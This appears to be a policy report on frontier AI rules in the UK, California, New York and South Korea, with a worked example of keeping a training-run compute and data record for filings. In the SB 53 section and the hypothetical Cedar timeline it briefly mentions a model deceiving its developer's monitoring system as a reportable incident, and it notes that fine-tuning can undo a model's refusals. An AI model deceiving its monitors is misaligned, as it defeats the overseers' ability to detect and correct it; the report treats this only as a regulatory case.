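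These commitments cover an earlier stage than the testing agreements do. A company that keeps them has to consider the dangers of a training run before it starts, and will probably write down some assessment. But it doesn't have to send that assessment to anyone by a particular date, and the commitments set no compute threshold. The reference to home governments also does little for Britain, because most of the leading signatories are American.

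#### No government bill by December 2026

In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* found no bill or consultation 20 months later. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that nothing had changed under the next prime minister, Andy Burnham. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have introduced a bill giving the institute powers.

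Individual members of Parliament have been more active. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors". Monitoring could conceivably include notice of training runs. But the bill lacks government support, and bills without it rarely become law.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the House of Lords, is a more direct route. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments linked to statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. The government's own plans for the bill are tentative and concern AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

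In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause high-risk training, require independent checks and stop a release. The institute would supply technical evidence. One advantage of this division is that companies may talk more openly to scientists who can't punish them. But the regulator could only pause training runs it knew about, so the proposal would need some form of advance notice to work.

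### What a training-run record would add

A training-run record can't replace tests of the model, but it would help an institute prepare them and interpret the results.

| Question | Access to the model | Training-run record |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help with a cyberattack? | Direct evidence | A weak clue from its size and data |
| When will the next model be ready? | No answer | Planned dates and compute |
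| Had the model already seen the test questions? | Hard to establish | Data sources and filters may show it |
| Is the tested copy the one on sale? | Only if testers can compare the two | Dates and stages of the saved copies |
| Why did it fail a dangerous task? | Often unclear | May show that the developer removed relevant data |

Suppose testers receive a copy of the example run's model halfway through reinforcement learning, and it performs poorly at hacking. The company then trains the model on another 1.5 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts, which takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP for the parameter updates alone. The test result may be badly out of date by release. A record would show how much training followed the test, so the institute could ask for a newer copy.

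A model may give no useful answer about a dangerous virus because it has learned to refuse or because the developer filtered virology papers out of its training data. The difference matters because someone with the weights can often undo a refusal with a little fine-tuning, while restoring missing knowledge usually takes more work. A version without safeguards helps testers tell the two apart, and the filtering records would make them more confident.

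With copies of a model saved at different stages of training, an institute could also measure how quickly an ability grew with compute and use that to forecast the next model's abilities. The K2 Team released such copies publicly, so anyone can do this with its model, but a commercial developer would probably be reluctant to hand over so many versions.

Companies have reason to limit what they share. The Congressional Research Service warns that those who join the American framework may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and safety tests. It also warns that attackers could target the government systems that store the answers. An institute could get much of the benefit of fuller disclosure from a short extract of the company's records, covering dates, the compute used at each stage, which copy of the model was supplied, and any known overlap between the training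 data and the tests.

### Known terms of confidentiality

Under the American order, the terms should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, and the use and disclosure of what officials learn. The terms themselves are in the unpublished framework. The reported access logs would help trace a leak of the model, but it is unclear whether similar rules apply to documents about its training.

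The freedom of information case is better evidence of how the government treats what companies send. The government withheld the messages about trusted partners partly because they drew on confidential customer lists. It relied on the exemption for commercial secrets and on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. There would be a strong case for applying the commercial exemption to a training-run record that a company supplied voluntarily and normally kept private. The 2015 Act is less dependable. Florence and colleagues note that it lapsed for six weeks in 2025 and that Congress has since renewed it only for short periods.

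British law exempts information from disclosure in response to public requests if a company supplied it in confidence and could sue over its release, and has a separate exemption for commercial interests. Whether the institute may pass a company's records to other departments, or to CAISI, depends on agreements that outsiders can't read.

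## California, New York and South Korea: compute thresholds in other laws

California, New York and South Korea have laws for developers of very large models, all with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. None of these laws requires a company to report that it has started a training run. New York's comes closest, because from January 2027 a large developer must register with the state before developing a covered model there.

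### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

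A company can become a "frontier developer" before it has a frontier model. The definition covers anyone who has started training one and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold, so a company that begins a run planned at 1.5 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day. If it abandons the run at 4 × 10^25 operations, it apparently remains a frontier developer because it started the training, but it has no frontier model to which most of the duties could apply.

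Because later training counts, a model can also cross the threshold after its release. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning every quarter, the total passes 10^26 in the third quarter.

It is less clear whether a second company is covered when it fine-tunes a model already above the threshold. Training the modified model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A small firm that uses 10^23 operations to adapt someone else's model is therefore probably not covered.

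The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue is included, a small laboratory that belongs to a big technology company counts as large. Investment is not revenue, so an independent start-up that has raised $5 billion but earned little is not a large developer, however big its model.

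Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report and publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack by the model that causes more than $1 billion of damage. Developers do not have to state the training compute or describe the data in any of these documents.

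#### What the Office of Emergency Services receives

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

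Large developers also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to an early warning, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. But they cover the risks of using a model, so a company would normally have nothing to send about one it had only begun to train.

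Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

California's thresholds may change, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

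### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the amendments brought the law closer to California's but left some marked differences. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's. It applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research by the state's accredited universities.

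DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, will receive the filings. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state opened its online portal on 10 November 2026.

New York's law differs most from California's in requiring a disclosure statement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file, and it must also pay a share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or earlier if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

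The statement identifies the developer and doesn't have to list its models or training runs. A registered company could start a run ten times larger than its last one without filing anything new. The office could probably change this without new legislation, because the Act lets it add to what the statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements.

DIGIT must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so a company that registers for its first frontier model will reveal that it has started or is about to start a run of more than 10^26 operations. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, so a company might be tempted to delay. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a state spokesperson would not explain how officials would act against companies that did not register.

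New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has, so a company can't wait for its investigation to finish. As in California, developers must warn of imminent danger within 24 hours. Infobae notes that the 24-hour warning does not replace the 72-hour report.

Large developers must also summarise their internal-use assessments every three months. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends. A developer can propose another schedule, but in New York the office must approve it. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

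Illinois will have a similar law, SB 315, from the start of 2027. The Paypers reports that it adds independent audits of compliance.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the decree treats an AI system as "high-performance" if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total. Compute may not be the only criterion, since Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which describes the September 2025 drafts, calls the test a "compute-and-risk gateway".

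The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly treats the decree's threshold as a computing speed. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion Nvidia H100 chips.

The company responsible for a high-performance system must manage its risks and protect its users throughout the system's life, and must report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how it has done so. Baker Botts describes a Safety Assurance Notice, a set of detailed rules under the decree, that specifies what companies must document and when they must file. There is no sign that a company must separately report planning or starting a training run.

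The role of South Korea's AI safety institute in this process is unclear. The ministry could presumably ask the institute to examine a company's report. But a company must still report to the ministry, even if it sends its model to the institute for testing.

Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials saw the safety duties as a world first, although the EU's duties for systemic-risk models already applied. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government set such a high threshold to cover as few companies as possible.

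The penalties are also small. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* gives a maximum fine of 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for offences such as disobeying an order from the minister to correct a breach. It does not list failing to file a safety report as an offence, so the ministry would apparently have to order a company to file one before it could impose a fine. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily. The suspension was due to last at least a year, until late January 2027 or later.

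### Compute facts to keep

A developer needs more than one number to work out which of these laws apply.

| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Planned compute, with the date of the plan | In California and New York, a developer's status depends on what it intends when training starts |
| Operations used so far, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Later training can take a model over the threshold |
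| Integer operations | California and New York count them alongside floating-point operations |
| The company's own compute, separate from that behind any weights it started from | A company that only adapts another's model is probably not a frontier developer |
| Compute used to generate synthetic data, as a separate figure | Neither state law specifies whether it counts |
| Revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year | The $500 million test |
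| Where the company develops, deploys and operates the model | New York's law requires a connection to the state |

The state laws provide no counting method or margin of error, which could matter near the threshold. Suppose a company uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and another 1.0 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. Under the European Commission's rules, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. In California, the company could argue for the lower figure because the law lists only the original training run and later modifications. That argument is reasonable, but the law also refers generally to computing power used to train the model, which might include making the training data.

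A cautious company would treat itself as covered, since a transparency report costs little compared with a run of that size. If it decides it is not covered, it should record why. The National Law Review recommends a "coverage memorandum" that sets out the model's classification, the computing assumptions, the revenue of affiliates, the links to New York and any exceptions.

### What companies may redact

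California and New York have the same rule for published documents. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

A developer will rarely need this rule to protect its compute figures or data sources, because it doesn't have to publish them. The rule is more useful for the safety framework, which has to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights, because a detailed account would help someone steal them.

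The redaction rule does not cover what a company sends to state officials. SB 53 instead exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law, and requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to the summaries. New York has similar protections, but its text appears to contain a drafting error. The exemption refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption to the summaries, as the legislature evidently intended, though the state could easily remove the doubt.

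In South Korea, companies send the safety report to the ministry, not to the public. The Act does not appear to give companies an express right to redact the report, so a company worried about a trade secret would have to raise this with the ministry before filing.

### Whether federal law has overridden the states

By early December 2026, federal law had not overridden either state law. Congress can override state laws by passing a statute, which is called preemption, but Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

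The Trump administration has tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge them. It also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. The following March, the administration proposed to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). Such a ban would threaten most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that existing federal rules displace some state AI laws.

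Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replies that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state law in this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Butler is right about the executive order, which directs federal officials and does not repeal anything. The administration could still win in court, and federal pressure can lead a state to change its law without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

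The most important bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a House Republican and a House Democrat introduced in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The word "new" might exempt existing state laws, but companies would surely litigate the point.

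In November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version in which federal law would set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. New York's 72-hour deadline would presumably stand if the federal one were longer. The full text was not yet public, and it is unclear how this fits with a three-year preemption clause that a Utah legislator criticised at the debate Keith covered. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely in 2027.

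Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, said in the same debate that companies need one harmonised national approach. California and New York have already harmonised part of their rules for frontier models by using the same compute and revenue tests. The more obvious conflict is between their deadlines for reporting incidents. Both laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead, although under New York's law the company would still have to send the state copies of its reports.

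### The example run and one of 2 × 10^26

The example run, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is well below the threshold in all three places, so its developer has no duties under these provisions and has to notify only the European Commission.

Suppose that Cedar, another imagined company, plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Cedar is privately owned, earned $2 billion in 2026 and has researchers in California and New York who will work on the model. The run takes about 117 days on 50,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation.

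| Date in 2027 | Event | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Training starts | Cedar is a large frontier developer and needs a published framework | Same, and it needs a disclosure statement on file |
| 28 April | Total passes 10^26 | No filing | No filing |
| 10 May | Cedar discovers that the model has deceived its monitoring system, in a way that counts as a critical safety incident | Report due by 25 May | Report due by 13 May |
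| 26 June | Training ends | No filing | No filing |
| 1 September | Release | Transparency report | Transparency report |

If the deception had happened on 10 April, Cedar could have argued that it had nothing to report, because both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and the model had used only about 7 × 10^25 by then. Officials could have replied that the laws cover developers from the start of training, which would make little sense if incidents during most of a run did not count. Cedar would have been wise to report the incident either way.

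If there were no incident, the states might first learn of the model from the internal-use summaries. If Cedar's engineers began using an early copy in May and the company assessed the catastrophic risks, New York would expect a summary by 30 July, about a month before release. Neither state would necessarily learn that the run had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

In South Korea, the run would meet the compute test on 28 April. If Cedar offered its model there and the model met any other conditions, the company would need a risk management plan, measures to protect users and a report to the ministry. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to check their obligations before launching in Korea, so Cedar should prepare the report before September.

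If Cedar had earned only $300 million in 2026 and had no large affiliates, it would still have to report the deception to both US states and publish a basic transparency report, but it would not need a framework, disclosure statement or quarterly summaries in 2027. If its revenue then passed $500 million during 2027, those three duties would begin on 1 January 2028, even if it had not trained another model.

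## One training-run record, worked through from plan to release

The EU, California and New York ask about many of the same facts, so a developer can save work by keeping one training-run record and preparing each filing from it. The record below covers the example run, which trained a dense model with 100 billion parameters using 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP. The dates and log details are invented.

The EU's Model Documentation Form is too brief to serve as the company's record. Oliver and Bommasani, in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, present the form as a single place for compiling what the Act requires. It holds rounded totals and short descriptions, but has no space for forecasts, abandoned training steps or discarded data, which an official would want to see if a total looked wrong.

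### The plan and the first estimate

On 8 January 2027 the company's managers approve a plan for pre-training followed by a short stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage the model will generate 1 trillion tokens of attempts at problems and train on half of them. The synthetic data is already finished.

| Work | Status on 8 January | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Finished in December | 1.0 × 10^24 |
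| Pre-training | Planned | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | Planned | 5 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 9.3 × 10^24 |

The total is below 10^25, so the company sends no notice. It records the formula, the inputs, the likely error and the name of the engineer who made the estimate. With a 30 per cent error, the run could reach 1.2 × 10^25, so the company also writes down why it expects no further training.

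The plan must match the chip bookings. This plan calls for 1,000 rented chips for reinforcement learning until 24 March. If the company had already reserved 2,000 until late May, an official could argue that it had expected a longer run from the start. The two-week period for notifying the European Commission would then have ended on 22 January.

### The hardware log and the running total

The hardware log gets a new line whenever the number, type or location of the chips changes. All the chips in this run are Nvidia H100s.

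| Dates | Work | Chips | Location | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November to 21 December 2026 | Generating synthetic data | 2,000 | Rented cloud | 20% | 9.9 × 10^23 |
| 18 January to 14 February 2027 | Pre-training | 8,000 | Company's own site | 40% | 7.66 × 10^24 |
| 1 to 24 March | Reinforcement learning, as planned | 1,000 | Rented cloud | 25% | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 25 March to 21 May | Reinforcement learning, extended | 2,000 | Rented cloud | 25% | 2.48 × 10^24 |

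These lines add up to about 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 2 per cent below the architecture-based total.

The close match between the two estimates is weak evidence that they are right if the company calculated utilisation in the usual way, from the number of tokens processed per second. During pre-training its chips processed about 5.4 million tokens a second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 41 per cent of the cluster's peak speed. If the company puts this 41 per cent into the hardware formula, it gets 6 · P · D back. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if utilisation comes from another source, such as the chips' own counters of how busy their arithmetic units were.

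A script updates the running total every day, with a separate column for each stage. The company can then leave out synthetic data for a law that doesn't count it, without reconstructing the figure later.

### The data log

Each source of data has its own entry. Here is a shortened version for pre-training:

| Source | Date obtained | Permission | Tokens before filtering | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
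| Public datasets | July 2026 | Licence of each dataset | 20 trillion | 7 trillion |
| Company's own crawl | March 2025 to August 2026 | Website rules, saved on the day of each visit | 14 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Licensed text | May 2026 | Contracts, with permitted uses and end dates | 0.6 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Synthetic text | November to December 2026 | Generated by the company's earlier model | 5 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

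The company needs both token columns. The European Commission measures the size band in the public summary after pre-processing, so the company uses the right-hand column to find its band. For synthetic text, it uses the left-hand column to count compute, because that count includes the 3.5 trillion discarded tokens.

The log also records how many times the company trained on each source. If it had trained twice on 6.5 trillion tokens, it would still use 13 trillion in the compute formula, but the dataset would fall into a lower public band.

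The log records a figure for each website in the crawl, and the company uses these figures to compile the domain list in the public summary. It couldn't do so if its data pipeline dropped web addresses after filtering. Saving each site's robots.txt file on the day of the visit also matters, because the owner may change the rules later.

The template also has a field for the month when the provider last obtained data. If the log recorded dates only for crawled pages, the provider would enter August 2026, although the synthetic text dates from December.

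The filters use compute too. If the company ran a classifier with 1 billion parameters over all 39.6 trillion tokens, it used about 7.9 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's annex doesn't mention this use of compute. Including it would add only 0.7 per cent to the total, so the company can note the figure and leave it out of the estimate.

### Lineage, checkpoints and decisions

The lineage entry lists every earlier model that contributed to the new one. The example run started from random weights and had no parent model for distillation, so its only ancestor is the model that generated the synthetic text. The company should state that the run inherited no weights, because otherwise an official can't tell whether there were none or the company left them out. The entry matters more for the next model. If the company starts that model from the finished weights, it inherits 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP and is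 above the threshold before its first training step.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model. Pre-training took 500,000 steps of 26 million tokens each, and the company kept 100 checkpoints, one for every 5,000 steps. For each checkpoint, it records the step, the date, the running compute total, the storage location and who has access. It also records a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Altering the file changes the hash. The *Model Documentation Form* gives a secure hash as an example of evidence that a model is authentic.

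If a copy of the model were stolen, the list of copies would also help the company work out which one was taken, which would be hard without knowing how many exist. The European Commission treats a serious cybersecurity breach involving a systemic-risk model, including the removal of its parameters, as a serious incident that the provider must report.

Each entry in the decision log includes the date, the person responsible, the reason for the change, and the forecast before and after it. A typical entry reads "22 March 2027: head of reinforcement learning asks for 6 trillion tokens of attempts instead of 1 trillion; scores still rising; forecast would go from 9.3 × 10^24 to 1.18 × 10^25." Engineers usually have this information in messages and meeting notes already, but they need to copy it into the record before they forget which message mattered.

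### Where each entry comes from and who sees it

Most of the record can come from software the company already uses, such as the job scheduler, which assigns work to chips, and the data loader, which feeds text to the model during training.

| Entry | System that produces it | Duty that uses it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and forecasts | Planning documents, chip bookings | Timing of the EU notice; developer's status in California and New York | Firm only; AI Office on request |
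| Hardware log | Job scheduler, cloud invoices, chip monitoring | Compute method, training time and energy in the EU documentation | AI Office on request; national authorities on request, with training time in bands |
| Running compute total | Script that combines scheduler and training logs | EU notice and documentation; thresholds in other laws | AI Office in the notice; national authorities on request, rounded |
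| Data sources and dates | Crawler, download records | EU documentation and public summary | Public, mostly as categories and selected names |
| Licences | Contract database | Account of how the provider obtained the rights | Public sees only that licensed data exists; regulators on request see how the provider obtained the rights |
| Tokens and filters | Data pipeline, data loader | EU documentation; size band in the public summary | Regulators on request; companies building on the model see a description of the cleaning; public sees the band |
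| Synthetic data and discards | Logs of the generating jobs | Compute total; public summary | Public sees the names of generating models that are on the market; discards stay with the firm unless a regulator asks |
| Lineage | Model registry | Inherited compute; EU documentation and public summary | Everyone sees the name of any marketed model that this one modifies |
| Checkpoints | Storage system | Proof of authenticity; incident reports | Firm only; regulators on request for the hash of a distributed model |
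| Decisions | Minutes, change requests | Date when the two weeks began; reasons for design choices | Firm only; regulators on request |

"Firm only" means nobody outside the firm routinely gets the entry. The AI Office could still ask for it under Article 91. A testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute could receive an extract by agreement.

### From the first forecast to an information request

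The January forecast holds until 22 March, when the head of reinforcement learning asks for the longer run. Managers approve it two days later. A cautious company counts the notice period from the request, which makes the deadline 5 April. This company sends its notice through EU SEND on 30 March.

| Date | Event | Compute used | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2027 | Plan approved | 1.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
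| 14 February | Pre-training ends | 8.8 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 24 March | Longer run approved | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 |
| 30 March | Notice sent | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.18 × 10^25 |
| 10 April | Running total passes 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^25 |
| 8 June | Release and public summary | 1.18 × 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^25 |
| 3 April 2028 | Information request | 1.33 × 10^25 | 1.33 × 10^25 |

The notice could be this short:

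The provider's notification under Article 52(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 includes its name and contact details, the model's working title, and an estimated cumulative training compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To get this estimate, the provider calculated the operations per token from the model's architecture and multiplied them by measured or planned token counts. The total covers pre-training, generating private synthetic data (including discarded samples), and reinforcement learning. The expected error is within 30 per cent.

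A competitor who stole this notice would learn that a large model was coming and that its developer used private synthetic data and reinforcement learning, as many developers do. The notice gives no parameter count, number of tokens, chip type, data source or release date. The competitor couldn't work out the parameter count from the total compute, because a dense model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would use the same amount as one with 400 billion trained on 5 trillion. If the company had written "six operations per parameter per token", it would also have suggested that the model was dense.

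At release, the company prepares the public summary from the data log. It ticks "more than 10 trillion tokens", names its large public datasets and attaches the list of domains. It leaves out each source's share of the data and the compute total because the template requires neither.

By April 2028 the company has updated the model several times, adding 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Office now asks for the training compute and an explanation of it. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories must supply the most up-to-date version of the requested information within the period the AI Office sets. The company should therefore report 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though it gave 1.2 × 10^25 in its notice.

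Each figure was correct on its date, and the company can show this from its log of updates. If it had overwritten its old totals, it would have to explain the difference from memory, and it might not be able to say whether the person who wrote the notice knew about the later training.

### What readers can work out by combining figures

Suppose the company mentions 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a public presentation. Anyone can set that beside the band in the public summary, which puts the data at more than 10 trillion tokens. If the model is dense, the 6 · P · D rule gives a limit on its size:

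P < (1.2 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 10^13) = 200 billion parameters

The estimate may be 30 per cent too low, so a careful reader would set the limit at 260 billion. For a mixture-of-experts model, the limit applies only to the active parameters.

Companies that build on the model can narrow this further because the developer gives them a parameter band. If the developer ticks "100B–500B", they know the model has between 100 billion and about 200 billion parameters. They can then reverse the calculation and put the training text at 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which gives them both figures to within a factor of two even though the developer disclosed neither.

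The EU form has a similar weakness. National authorities see only a range for the number of parameters, but they also see a benchmark of the compute used to run the model, given to two significant figures, with a description of the task. If the task is to generate 100,000 tokens, the example model uses about 2.0 × 10^16 FLOP. Each token takes two operations per parameter, so an official can divide that figure by 200,000 to get 100 billion parameters.

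The energy entry also lets national authorities estimate training compute much more precisely than the order of magnitude the form is supposed to give them. They see the training time only as "less than 1 month", but they see the energy as 3,800 megawatt-hours. An H100 rated at 700 watts uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours a day, so an official who knows the chip type can calculate about 226,000 chip-days. At a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, pre-training took between 5.8 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

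These officials have a duty of confidentiality under Article 78, so the public combination is the more serious leak. But a company can't rely on the bands to protect its parameter count.

#### Ways to limit the leaks

Rounding the compute figure conceals little. If the company had reported "about 1 × 10^25 FLOP", the true figure could be as high as 1.5 × 10^25, and the limit on parameters would rise only from 200 billion to 250 billion. A wide band, such as "between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP", conceals much more because it raises the limit to 1.7 trillion parameters, from which a competitor could learn almost nothing.

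The company can also keep its filings separate, although the European Commission receives them all through EU SEND. If the notice contains only the compute figure and the method, a successful public request for the notice won't also release the cluster specification. Keeping the filings separate doesn't stop the AI Office from combining documents it already holds.

Before answering a request, the company should work out what the new figures would reveal when combined with those it has already supplied. It could then ask whether a national authority that wants the energy figure also needs the inference benchmark.

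The company can offer to let officials read the most sensitive entries, such as the proportions of each data source, on its premises without taking a copy. This leaves less for an intruder to steal from the authority, but officials can't return to the entries later or easily show them to a specialist. The AI Office could refuse and demand a copy. Cryptographic methods can sometimes prove a fact about the entries without revealing them.

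### How records fail in practice

#### Several clouds

Cloud companies often charge by the server-hour, and a server used for AI training usually contains eight chips. An accountant who enters server-hours as chip-hours would therefore report an eighth of the real compute. The company should convert every invoice to chip-hours when it arrives, and its cloud contracts should guarantee access to usage logs for as long as it may need them.

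Mixed hardware causes a less obvious error. Suppose the company had added 4,000 older A100 chips for the first seven days of pre-training. An engineer could average the speeds of all 12,000 chips, as the Commission's formula allows, and multiply by the full 28 days. That would count the A100s for 21 days they were not in use and add about 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP to the total, at 300 trillion operations per second for each A100. Calculating each period separately avoids the error.

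#### Synthetic data from another team

The team that trains a model often receives synthetic data as a finished dataset. If it counts only the 1.5 trillion tokens in the file, it will record 3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10^24. The example run would still be above the threshold, at 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, but the same undercount could put the recorded total for a slightly smaller run below it.

The simplest safeguard is to accept no synthetic dataset without a note of the model that generated it, the number of tokens generated and the number kept. If nobody counted the discarded tokens, the company can estimate the compute from the chip-hours. It should also give each dataset a permanent identifier, because when the company uses the same private dataset for a second model, the Commission's rule appears to count the compute used to generate it again in that model's total.

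#### Restarted runs

Suppose pre-training had occupied the cluster for 30 days, including one day of downtime and one day of training that the company abandoned when it returned to an earlier checkpoint. At 40 per cent utilisation, the full 30-day booking would give 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 7.66 × 10^24 for the 28 useful days.

The data loader's token count can also be misleading, because it may include tokens from abandoned steps. If the company goes back from step 310,000 to step 306,000, it discards 104 billion tokens and 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP. It's safer to multiply the number of steps in the final model's history by the tokens per step. The company should list each restart, with the two step numbers and the cause, so that it can reconcile this figure with the scheduler.

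#### Deleted data

A company may have to delete data because a licence has ended or it collected personal information unlawfully. It should delete the content but keep its entry in the training-run record, including the source, dates, token count, filters, reason for deletion and a hash of the old file. The model was still trained on the data, so the documentation and public summary have to cover it.

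The Commission's allowance for gaps in older models' summaries would not help here. Lawyers should approve each deletion, since a court hearing a copyright case may want the company to keep the same files that a privacy authority wants deleted.

### Existing formats and their gaps

Software companies already make inventories, called software bills of materials, that could hold part of this record. These are machine-readable lists of a program's components, modelled on manufacturers' parts lists. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) lists SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, among the dominant standards. It argues that the current versions don't fully capture datasets and models, or the chain of pre-training, fine-tuning and redeployment.

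SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile, a set of fields for describing models, including their energy use, data preprocessing and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses for training). The description of the training process goes in a single free-text field, *informationAboutTraining*. A company could type its compute total there, but other software couldn't reliably find the number or add it to another. A separate Build profile can hold the start and end times of a job. The AI profile's conformance rules concern only licences, so a file with no facts about training could still conform.

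The next version may come closer. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a release candidate with new profiles for hardware, services and operations. The hardware profile traces the origins of physical components but doesn't log how long a chip ran. The planned services profile would include data on resource consumption, which might suit rented clouds.

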